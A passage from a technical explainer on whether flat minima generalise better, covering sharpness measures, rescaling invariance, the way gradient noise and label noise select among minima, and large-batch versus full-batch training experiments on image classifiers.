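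We call that sum the adaptive trace. If the canyon's steep direction is a single weight of size 0.1 and every weight in the bowl has size 1, the adaptive trace is 100 × 0.1² = 1 for the canyon and 200 for the bowl. The adaptive version of the largest eigenvalue is 1 for the canyon and 2 for the bowl, so the canyon is now flatter even in the worst case. A weight of exactly zero contributes nothing, however steep the loss is in its direction.

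### Three arguments for flatness

The shifted-valley picture from the opening section assumes that the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss, and that its minimum is about as far from the training minimum in a narrow valley as in a wide one. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that nothing in principle justifies treating the test loss as a shifted copy of the training loss. They sketch an alternative in which the test loss is the training loss plus some perturbation, and a flat minimum can then have a larger generalisation gap than a sharp one.

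Suppose instead that the test loss is the training loss plus 0.1 × w. In a valley with curvature h, this tilt moves the lowest point by 0.1/h, which is 0.1 when h is 1 but only 0.001 when h is 100. The test loss of the solution found in training is then 0.005 above the valley's minimum in the wide valley and 0.00005 above it in the narrow one. The narrow valley was a hundred times worse under a fixed shift, but it is a hundred times better under a fixed tilt because its steep walls limit how far the minimum moves.

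The description-length argument dates from the 1990s. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber choose a tolerable training error and draw a box around the solution within which the error stays tolerable. The length of each edge sets how precisely one weight must be specified, and the number of bits needed to write down the weights is the sum of −log(half the edge length) over all the edges. If the tolerable rise in loss is 0.005, a weight along which the loss has curvature 1 can be off by 0.1, but a weight with curvature 100 can be off by only 0.01 and so needs about 3.3 more bits.

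Under this way of coding weights, flatter solutions have shorter descriptions. To get from short descriptions to little overfitting, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also assume that every minimum of the training error lies close to a solution that training on the true relation between inputs and outputs would favour. What they call the "closeness assumption" is the weak point of the argument, because networks can fit random labels, and a minimum that does so isn't close to any true relation. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, likewise writes that the benefit of simplicity cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions about the data and the architecture.

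The third argument uses a theorem. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the average test loss of a network whose weights have been randomly perturbed. The user must first choose a *prior*, a distribution over weights that does not depend on the training data. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, take a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with the same standard deviation ρ as the perturbation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples:

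average test loss ≤ training loss + average rise + 4 × √((|w|²/(2ρ²) + ln(2n/δ))/n)

The average rise is the sharpness term, and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. A larger ρ shrinks the last term but usually increases the average rise. The rise is smaller around a flat minimum, so ρ can be larger there, which gives a better bound. Neyshabur and colleagues stress that sharpness alone is not enough, since the size of the weights also matters.

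The theorem is sound, but it explains generalisation only if networks with a lower bound also have a lower test loss. The bound is only an upper limit on test loss, and often a very high one. Take a network with |w|² = 1,000, 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.1 the last term is about 4, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and is uninformative. At ρ = 1 the term falls to about 0.41, but the bound is then low only if the network keeps working after random changes of about 1 to every weight.

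Foret and colleagues derive a related bound for the unperturbed network, using the worst-case rise in loss instead of the average. They assume that random perturbation does not lower the test loss, which they expect to hold at the end of training but not everywhere. In their proof, the bound exceeds 1 whenever |w|² > ρ² × (exp(4n/k) − 1), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of parameters. With 50,000 examples, ten million parameters and their default ρ of 0.05, this happens when the length of the whole weight vector exceeds about 0.007, as it will in practically any trained network. The theory also does not explain why the worst case should matter more than the average. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) observes that such bounds do not distinguish the two, although in practice training for robustness to random perturbations improves generalisation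 too little.

*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) avoids the averaging with a bound that applies to a single solution, drawn from a distribution like exp(−L/T) in the previous section and weighted by a prior. The bound is tighter when the prior gives a large total volume to solutions with similar or lower training error. This volume includes solutions anywhere in parameter space, so the bound depends more directly on how plentiful they are than on low curvature at the one training found. The local learning coefficient, discussed later, measures volume around a single solution.

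### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic problem: the same function can sit at both a flat minimum and a sharp one. The smallest example is a network with two weights in a row:

f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x

Suppose the only training example has input x = 1 and target output 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly and computes f(x) = x for every input. At such a minimum, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace.

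| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.500 |
| Adaptive trace | 2 | 2 |

The two networks give identical outputs on all data, yet their ordinary measures of flatness differ by a factor of about 50. At (10, 0.1), shifting w₂ by 0.1 can set it to zero, which makes the output zero for every input.

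Dinh and colleagues prove the general result for networks of *rectified linear units*, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the input to such a unit doubles its output, so multiplying the weights into a layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has equivalent minima with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can be rescaled in a similar way. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that attention layers multiply two weight matrices together, so one can grow while the other shrinks without changing their product.

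The full volume of the low-loss region cannot distinguish flat minima from sharp ones, because it is infinite at every minimum. In the two-weight example, the region where w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 narrows as w₁ grows, but each tenfold increase in w₁, such as from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 100, adds the same area, so the total area is infinite.

The box in the description-length argument handles this rescaling better. At (10, 0.1), w₁ needs ten times less precision than at (1, 1) and w₂ needs ten times more, so the total number of bits stays the same. But this only works when there are as many incoming weights as outgoing ones. If a layer has 1,000 weights coming in and 10 going out, multiplying the incoming ones by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 saves about 3,300 bits without changing the function.

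The same problem arises in the fine-tuning experiments, because LoRA builds its correction by multiplying two matrices. Making one matrix ten times larger and the other ten times smaller leaves the model's behaviour unchanged on every prompt but changes the curvature of the loss. A difference in trace between a broad and a narrow solution could therefore come partly from the relative sizes of the two matrices in each run.

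The objection rules out any general law that sharp minima generalise badly. It doesn't show that training ends up at the lopsided minima in the proof. Dinh and colleagues accept that the good solutions found by standard algorithms tended to be flatter.

### Measures that do not change under rescaling

The simplest fix is to balance the layers before measuring. In the two-weight example, rescaling can raise the trace without limit but cannot lower it below 2, so this lowest value depends only on the function. Adaptive sharpness also removes the effect of rescaling, without a separate balancing step. When w₁ grows tenfold, so does the distance it may move, and the two changes cancel. Two other measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, are also unaffected by rescaling whole layers, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses them for that reason.

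Changes other than rescaling can also leave a function unchanged. For example, a small rank-2 LoRA correction computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) × x. Setting both a and b to (1, 0) gives the same function as setting both to (0.707, 0.707). For the same training example, the adaptive trace is 2 at the first setting and 1 at the second, while the ordinary trace is 2 at both. So even the adaptive measure can vary between two LoRA runs that learned the same correction. A researcher can avoid this by multiplying the matrices together and perturbing the combined weights.

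Dinh and colleagues also consider more general changes of coordinates. Describing the same weights with different numbers can give the minimum almost any curvature. For example, *weight normalisation*, a common technique, stores a weight vector as a length and a separate vector that gives only its direction. Rescaling the direction vector does not change the function, but it can make the minimum look arbitrarily flat or sharp.

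To deal with this, researchers can define distance by how much a move changes the network's predictions instead of its parameters. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) does this with the Fisher information matrix, and states that the resulting sharpness does not change under any smooth reparametrisation that preserves the function. But *Flatness After All?* (2025) points out that any choice of distance gives an invariant Hessian, and that the choice can decide whether a flat or a sharp minimum is preferable. In the two-weight example, one could measure distance by the change in the training output. The loss is then ½(output − 1)², which has a curvature of 1 at every minimum, so the measure is invariant but cannot distinguish between exact fits. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure.

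The scale of the outputs also distorts measures of flatness under *cross-entropy*, the loss that language models and most classifiers use. Cross-entropy rewards confidence in the right answer, so a model can appear flatter just because longer training has made it more confident. For a classifier with one weight w and a loss of ln(1 + exp(−w)) on its training example, raising w from 5 to 10 leaves the chosen label unchanged but lowers the curvature from 0.0066 to 0.000045 and the adaptive trace from 0.17 to 0.0045. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this in some of their tests by dividing the outputs by their spread before computing the loss.

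They also studied a simple model in which they knew what determined generalisation, and concluded from it that the right measure of sharpness depends heavily on the data. Combining sharpness with the size of the weights, as PAC-Bayes bounds suggest, has not settled which measure to use. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites rank correlations with generalisation of only 0.360 and 0.398 for two such combinations.

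Ordinary curvature still matters for where training ends up, because the training steps depend on how the weights are scaled. At a learning rate of 0.1, where the limit on curvature is 20, plain gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function. An effect that lowers the trace could therefore move the weights from the second point to the first without changing any output. Showing that gradient noise reduces the trace does not by itself show that it changes what the network has learned.

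## Which minima gradient noise selects

In the two-weight network w₂ × w₁ × x, every pair of weights with product 1 fits the training example perfectly, so the minima form a curve. Similarly, when a network has far more parameters than training examples, the exact fits usually form a connected surface with many dimensions, and plain downhill motion stops at the first point it reaches on that surface. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which gradient noise or step size could favour some points on the surface over others, but not all of these mechanisms favour flat points.

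### Which minima are stable

As the single-valley calculation showed, a full-batch run can stay in a minimum only if its curvature is at most 2/η. This condition is called *linear stability*, and mini-batches make it stricter. Suppose two training examples both have their lowest loss at w = 0, one with curvature 0 and the other with curvature 20, for an average of 10. At a learning rate of 0.15, a full-batch step multiplies w by −0.5, and the run converges. With one example per step, half the steps leave w unchanged and the other half multiply it by −2, so w grows in magnitude.

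More generally, let h be the average curvature and s² the variance of the curvature between examples. The average of w² shrinks only if:

h + s²/(Bh) < 2/η

The second term measures disagreement between examples, which *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) calls non-uniformity. SGD selects minima where both sharpness and non-uniformity are low, but a flatter minimum can be less uniform. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the two terms can total at most 20. A minimum where every example has curvature 19 is stable, but noise rules out a flatter one with an average curvature of 10 and a standard deviation of 12, because its total is 24.4. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) avoids the separate term. It uses the fact that real gradient noise tends to be strongest where curvature is high to bound flatness directly in terms of learning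 rate and batch size.

Under suitable assumptions, label noise (random errors in the training targets) keeps the Hessian trace below a constant times 1/η (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025, *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*). This can be much stricter than a limit on the largest eigenvalue, because many moderate curvatures add up to a large trace.

A stability limit excludes some minima but does not rank the rest. At a learning rate of 0.0001, plain full-batch training excludes only minima with curvature above 20,000. Larger learning rates can visibly change the solution even without gradient noise. Wu and colleagues used full-batch training to fit a network of 1,000 neurons to 30 noisy data points, and the fitted curve had fewer and fewer straight pieces as they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.5.

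### Drift under label noise

At an exact fit, every example has zero gradient, so the mini-batch noise disappears and plain SGD stops. *Label-noise SGD* keeps moving because it adds a fresh random error to each training label at every step. In the two-weight network, let r be the difference between the output and the noisy label. One update then gives exactly:

new (w₁² − w₂²) = old (w₁² − w₂²) × (1 − η²r²)

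Each noisy step makes the two weights slightly more equal in size, while the ordinary gradient keeps their product near 1, so the network computes nearly the same function throughout. Weights that start at (10, 0.1) drift towards (1, 1), and the trace falls from 100.01 to about 2. If r is typically 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01, halving the imbalance takes about 690,000 steps, and at half that learning rate it takes four times as many.

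Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared loss. Under label-noise SGD, an exact fit attracts nearby parameters only if no neighbouring exact fit has a smaller average squared gradient of the network's output over the training examples. This average is proportional to the Hessian trace. The theorem holds for networks of any width, depth and connectivity whose output has bounded derivatives up to third order.

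The drift can also change what a network has learned. Blanc and colleagues trained a model to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise. Error on new measurements stayed high without label noise, but fell to zero over a much longer period with it.

Their proof covers only small movements around one point. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to long paths, showing that label-noise SGD comes close to a point where the following sum has zero slope:

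training loss + (ησ²/B) × R

Here σ² is the variance of the label errors, and R approaches a quarter of the Hessian trace as the learning rate shrinks. At larger learning rates, R penalises high curvatures more heavily. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 1 adds 0.26 to R, close to a quarter of its value, but a curvature of 19 adds about 15, much more than a quarter of its value (4.75). The proof requires a smooth model, a learning rate safely below the stability limit and a start near an almost exact fit. It guarantees that training reaches a point where the drift balances, which may not be the flattest minimum.

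Damian and colleagues tested the effect on ResNet18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10. They started from two sets of weights that classified every training image correctly but recognised only 76% and 48% of new images. When they trained with labels flipped at random with probability 0.2, the trace fell and accuracy on new images rose to within one percentage point of what ordinary SGD reached from a random start, or higher.

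Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe how the parameters move among minima under any kind of noise, as the learning rate η approaches zero and the number of steps grows as 1/η². They assume that the minima form a smooth surface and that the loss curves in the same number of directions at every point on it. With label noise, the parameters move along this surface in the direction that reduces the trace of the Hessian fastest. With isotropic noise, they wander randomly along the surface, with a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero curvatures. The two kinds of noise can select different minima because splitting a fixed trace less evenly between two directions lowers the sum of the logarithms.

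Li and colleagues also use the theorem to prove that, for a linear model with d coefficients of which only k are non-zero, label-noise SGD needs a number of examples proportional to k × ln d. Full-batch training from large starting weights needs a number proportional to d.

These results depend on the form of the noise. *Shape Matters* (2020) studies a similar regression problem, in which many poor minima are only slightly sharper than the best one. Label noise or mini-batch noise can find the good solution there, but noise of equal strength in all directions is too weakly biased towards it. In a different problem, *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports that mini-batch SGD without label noise ended with a much larger test loss than label-noise SGD. For arbitrary noise, the drift may not lower any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues construct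 an example in which mini-batch SGD circulates forever.

Language models seldom fit their training text exactly, since the same opening words can continue in several ways. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on data containing two contradictory copies of each example, and they suggest that hard-to-fit data could have a similar effect. That makes the theorems more relevant to language models than their reliance on artificial label errors makes them seem. But the proofs do not cover Adam, and the drift takes many steps.

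### A penalty on large gradients

Step size creates a preference of its own. In a valley with curvature 1, a step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9, while continuous downhill motion over the same time multiplies it by 0.905. Adding a small term, (η/4) × |gradient|², to the loss changes the continuous multiplier to 0.900, which matches the real step more closely.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the corresponding term for SGD. They assume that training uses each example once per epoch, and they average the result over all possible orders of the mini-batches. To second order in the learning rate, the average run follows continuous motion on this modified loss:

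training loss + (η/4) × mean squared length of the mini-batch gradients

This happens because each mini-batch changes the point at which training computes the next gradient. Continuous downhill motion on the full loss, over the same total length, includes each mini-batch's effect on the gradients of all the mini-batches, including its own. In a real epoch, a mini-batch cannot affect its own gradient, and these missing effects add up to the penalty.

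For the four slopes −1, 1, 3 and 5, the squared full gradient is 4. Splitting the examples into two mini-batches at random gives a mean squared gradient of 5.67, so the penalty is about 42% larger than in full-batch training. The excess comes from gradient noise, and in a large dataset it is proportional to η/B. At an exact fit without label noise, all these gradients are zero, so the penalty is zero at every exact fit. With label noise, the penalty becomes ησ²/(4B) times the Hessian trace. Damian and colleagues reach the same expression by a quite different derivation, as the small-learning-rate term in their theorem.

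Smith and colleagues tested their account by adding the penalty to the loss. They trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 1/512, too low for the penalty that arises naturally in training to matter much. Accuracy on new images improved most when the added penalty's coefficient was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without the added penalty.

A second experiment tested the noise temperature by taking 16 small steps on each mini-batch instead of one large one. This leaves the SDE unchanged to first order but weakens the penalty. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. Temperature alone therefore did not explain the benefit of SGD in this network.

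The derivation requires the learning rate times the number of updates per epoch to be small. In the first experiment, this product is about 24 at a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64. The agreement between the experiment and the theory is encouraging, but the product is far too large for the derivation to guarantee it.

### Curvature that rises during training

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that curvature rose during full-batch training, so training does not always move towards flatter regions. In one experiment, a simple network learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose until it reached about 2/η. Wu and colleagues call this rise *progressive sharpening*. The eigenvalue then oscillated around that level for a while, a state known as the *edge of stability*, and the training loss did not fall at every step.

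Neither effect requires gradient noise. The shape of the loss surface leads training towards sharper regions, and the stability limit stops the curvature from rising further. The curvature levels off at about 20 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at about 200 with a learning rate of 0.01, so the higher learning rate gives the flatter minimum even without noise. The modified loss of Smith and colleagues does not describe this regime, because it assumes that the learning rate is well below the stability limit.

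Whether a run becomes sharper or flatter also depends on where it starts. If every run ends at a curvature of 50, one that starts at 10 becomes sharper and one that starts at 200 becomes flatter, so neither change alone shows which minima training selects. A fair test needs a model with many equally good minima, where we can compare the final curvature with the lowest curvature among them.

### A model where noise can prefer sharp minima

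Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, analysed such a model, a *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row with no other operation between them. The training labels come from a fixed linear rule plus random noise, which can be stronger in some outputs than in others. As in the two-weight network, rescaling the layers against each other gives infinitely many exact solutions, some of them arbitrarily sharp.

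They start from the gradient penalty in the previous subsection. When the learning rate is very small, the training loss comes first, and the penalty only breaks ties between its minima. SGD then selects the minimum with the smallest gradient fluctuation, which is the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradient. With independent label noise, fluctuation and sharpness differ in how they weight the outputs:

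sharpness = sum over outputs of |gradient of the output|²

fluctuation ∝ sum over outputs of (noise variance × |gradient of the output|²)

Both formulas average over the inputs. Sharpness here means the Hessian trace. If the noise variance is the same in every output, the fluctuation and the sharpness are proportional, so SGD selects the flattest solution. If one output has much less noise than the others, a large gradient there adds little to the fluctuation but adds as much to the sharpness as it would in any other output.

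A network with two layers, two inputs and two outputs shows how this happens. Suppose the correct rule copies each input to the matching output, and the first output has label noise with standard deviation 1. The label error on an output reaches the first layer multiplied by the second-layer weight. On a quiet output, a large second-layer weight therefore adds little fluctuation, and it allows a small first-layer weight. That in turn reduces the noise in the second layer's gradients. The formula of Xu and colleagues gives these results:

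| Noise in the second output | First- and second-layer weights for that output | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 and 2.7 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 and 8.4 | 146 |
| 0.001 | 0.038 and 27 | 1,418 |

In every row, a solution with a trace of 8 fits equally well. The trace that SGD selects can grow without limit as the noise becomes more uneven. That trace doesn't depend on the starting weights, so SGD moves toward flatter solutions in some runs and sharper ones in others.

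The earlier label-noise theorems are consistent with this result because they apply to models with a single output, where noise cannot be uneven between outputs.

In an experiment on a three-layer network with noise of 10 and 0.1 in its two outputs, the trace rose during training with mini-batches of 10. The theory predicts a final trace of 258 for these settings, compared with 12 for the flattest solution. The rise stopped when Xu and colleagues switched partway through to full-batch training on 1,000 examples. This is good evidence that mini-batch noise caused the rise, and it distinguishes the effect from progressive sharpening, which also occurs in full-batch training.

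They then tested several kinds of small nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a transformer with one attention layer. The trace was higher when label noise was more uneven, for both squared loss and cross-entropy. It levelled off when the imbalance was very large, which they attribute to slow convergence.

These tests are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its cause. In several of them, a student network with 4 hidden units learned from a teacher with 100, so there was probably no surface of exact fits to choose from. The total noise also varied. The transformer comparison was between noise of 4 in all eight outputs and noise of 4 in one output and 0.04 in the other seven, so the second condition had about an eighth of the total variance. Weaker noise might have done less to counter the sharpening that occurs without any noise.

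Xu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain sharpening in language models, since words such as "the" are often easier to predict than nouns and verbs. But cross-entropy behaves differently from squared loss. If the true frequencies of the next word match the model's predicted probabilities, the mean squared gradient of a single example equals the Hessian trace, however uneven the uncertainty is, so low fluctuation and low sharpness coincide. Their cross-entropy test on MNIST added Gaussian noise to the labels, and the equality does not hold for such labels. The mechanism could still matter in a language model whose probabilities are badly calibrated, as they may be after several epochs on a small dataset.

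This exact counterexample refutes the claim that gradient noise always favours flat minima, but it does not show that large networks usually end up in sharp ones. The theory covers small learning rates, leaves out the edge of stability, and describes where training ends but not how long it takes. Every minimum in the model also computes the same function, so which one training reaches does not affect the output.

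Broad and narrow solutions to the insecure-code task differ in their outputs only on prompts outside that task. If SGD favours low fluctuation, which of the two it favours depends on how much their gradients vary across the training examples. The broad solution could be flatter and still have gradients that vary more.

### Collapse onto simpler networks

Noise can also push training towards simpler networks that fit the data less well. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are usually zero too, so the neuron stays switched off. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical.

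Near such a region, the noise is proportional to the distance from it. Suppose each step multiplies the distance by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average distance grows by 5% per step, but a run that takes one step of each kind ends up at 0.9 times its original distance. After 100 steps, a typical run is about 200 times closer than when it started, while a few runs have moved far enough away to keep the average high. Random multiplication therefore moves most runs inwards even when the average slope points outwards.

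If the noise is strong enough, the parameters can settle at a saddle point or even at a local maximum of the training loss. Chen and colleagues show that noise prevents a linear network from learning patterns whose signal falls below a threshold proportional to the learning rate. This noise favours simplicity at the expense of fit, rather than selecting among equally good minima. Selection among equally good minima can also favour simplicity. For one class of two-layer networks, *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that lowering the Hessian trace under label noise makes all the neurons converge to the same weight vector.

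Chen and colleagues found large groups of nearly identical neurons in two trained image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. In their theory the strength of the pull depends on η/B, but changing the batch size had no simple effect. The learning-rate result may therefore have causes other than gradient noise.

LoRA has the structure that makes collapse possible. Its correction is a sum of components, each the product of two vectors, and a component whose vectors are both zero receives no gradient. Strong enough noise could remove weak components and lower the correction's rank. But Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning may have been too short for this, since it took 43 steps per epoch and the VGG-16 runs lasted 100,000 steps.

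## Large-batch and full-batch experiments

Researchers can't tell from theory alone whether gradient noise usually leads large networks to flat minima, so they have also varied the noise in real training runs by changing the batch size. A larger batch reduces the noise, but it also means fewer updates if the number of epochs is fixed, or more passes through the same data if the number of updates is fixed. Much of the dispute since 2016 has been about which of these changes lowers accuracy.

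### The large-batch gap

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, using mini-batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They ran each setup from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. The sharpness figures are percentages on their worst-case measure, in which each weight w can change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). In the table, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 kinds of object, and TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech.

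| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, batch of 10% | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, batch of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
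| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch runs had not simply failed to fit the data. These results support the premise that gradient noise favours flat minima. They are also consistent with the premise that flat minima generalise better, but they show only a correlation, because batch size changed both flatness and generalisation.

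Keskar and colleagues also trained a network with small batches for up to 100 epochs, saved a copy after each epoch, and continued training from every copy with large batches. Starting from the earliest copies led to sharp minima and no gain in accuracy, while starting from later ones led to flatter minima and better accuracy. Large-batch training could therefore reach a flat minimum once small-batch training had brought the network to a flat region.

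One weakness of the sharpness figures is that they can change when the function a network computes does not. All six networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales the inputs to each neuron using their average and spread over the mini-batch, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature by the square of that constant. Keskar and colleagues found that small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as large-batch ones. If their weights were also 3 to 10 times as large, the curvature in those layers would be 9 to 100 times lower with no change in function. The allowed movement hardly corrects for this, because |w| + 1 is close to 1 for any small weight.

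Keskar and colleagues' own results also count against the link between flatness and accuracy. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images, the accuracy gap between large and small batches mostly closed, but the large-batch minima stayed sharp, with a sharpness value of 469 for the deep CIFAR-10 network. That network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The deep CIFAR-100 network also did better with large batches, while the two shallow networks did worse with them by only 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points.

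### Fewer updates or less noise

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) argued in *Train longer, generalize better* that large-batch runs did worse because they made too few updates. Over the same number of epochs, a batch size of 4,096 gives a thirty-second as many updates as a batch size of 128. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, much as a particle's distance grows with time when it must cross ever higher barriers. If a flat minimum of width d lies at least a distance d away, the number of updates needed to reach it grows exponentially with d. This explanation still assumes that flat minima generalise better.

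They made three changes to large-batch training, one after another:

- They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, or about 5.7 for a 32-fold increase.
- They computed the batch-normalisation averages over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch, a method they called *ghost batch normalisation*.
- They trained for more epochs, so that both batch sizes received the same number of updates.

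A 44-layer image classifier reached 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with small batches and 86.1% with large ones. The three changes raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.3%, then 90.5%, then 93.1%. Across six networks, the final large-batch accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below the small-batch result to 2 points above it.

Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the batch size itself was not the problem, but this does not mean noise was unnecessary, because their changes restored it. The random part of an update has variance η²σ²/B, and their learning-rate rule multiplied η² by 32 to match the 32-fold increase in B. The large-batch run therefore had as much random movement in each update as the small-batch run, and after the third change it made just as many updates.

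In their 2020 study of the benefit of noise, Smith and colleagues also gave every batch size the same number of updates, but used much larger batches. They trained the same Wide-ResNet as in their scaling-rule experiment for 9,765 updates, again tuned the learning rate at each batch size, and computed the normalisation averages over groups of 64 examples throughout.

| Batch size | Approximate epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
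|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

The run with the largest batches was 5 points less accurate on new images than the run with a batch size of 2,048. Too little optimisation cannot explain the drop, because the largest-batch run fitted the training data better. It also trained on each image 16 times as often, which might have encouraged memorisation, but Smith and colleagues found that stopping earlier did not improve accuracy at a batch size of 16,384. They found a similar drop at very large batch sizes in several other networks, including some without batch normalisation.

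The two studies are compatible. At 4,096, the batch size that Hoffer and colleagues used, Smith and colleagues saw a drop of only 0.2 points from the peak. The claim that large batches carry no inherent penalty therefore holds for batches of up to several thousand images on CIFAR-10, but not for batches containing a third or more of the dataset.

Smith and colleagues also varied the length of training at a fixed batch size of 64. The learning rate that gave the best test accuracy only halved between 50 and 6,400 epochs, while the rate that gave the lowest training loss fell much faster. They took this as evidence for an ideal noise temperature early in training. But at a fixed batch size, temperature and learning rate change together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. These accuracy comparisons also do not test whether flatness is why noise helps.

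### Full-batch training that matches SGD

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) give the strongest counterexample to the claim that generalization requires gradient noise. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images in every update, and changed the training method step by step until the results matched those of a well-tuned SGD run.

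| Training method | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings and epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

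Clipping shortened the full gradient whenever its length exceeded 0.25. Full-batch training ran close to the stability limit, where the loss sometimes jumped sharply, and clipping kept the weights from moving too far when this happened. Clipping also brought the training loss down to about the level SGD reached.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues had derived the gradient penalty as a term describing the average effect of mini-batches in SGD. Geiping and colleagues added it explicitly to the loss. They divided the training images into fixed blocks instead of random mini-batches, first with 128 images per block and then with 32, and penalised the mean squared length of the block gradients. Each update still used every block.

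Some randomness remained because the program shifted and mirrored the images at random during training. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. With no altered images, it reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its standard settings and 90.07% after they retuned SGD's learning rate. With the settings developed for ResNet-18, full-batch training slightly outperformed SGD on three other networks. On a fourth, VGG-16, it needed looser clipping and was half a percentage point less accurate than SGD.

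### What the gradient penalty replaces

One objection is that the penalty smuggles the effect of noise back in. The mean squared length of the block gradients splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared block gradient = squared full gradient + variance between blocks

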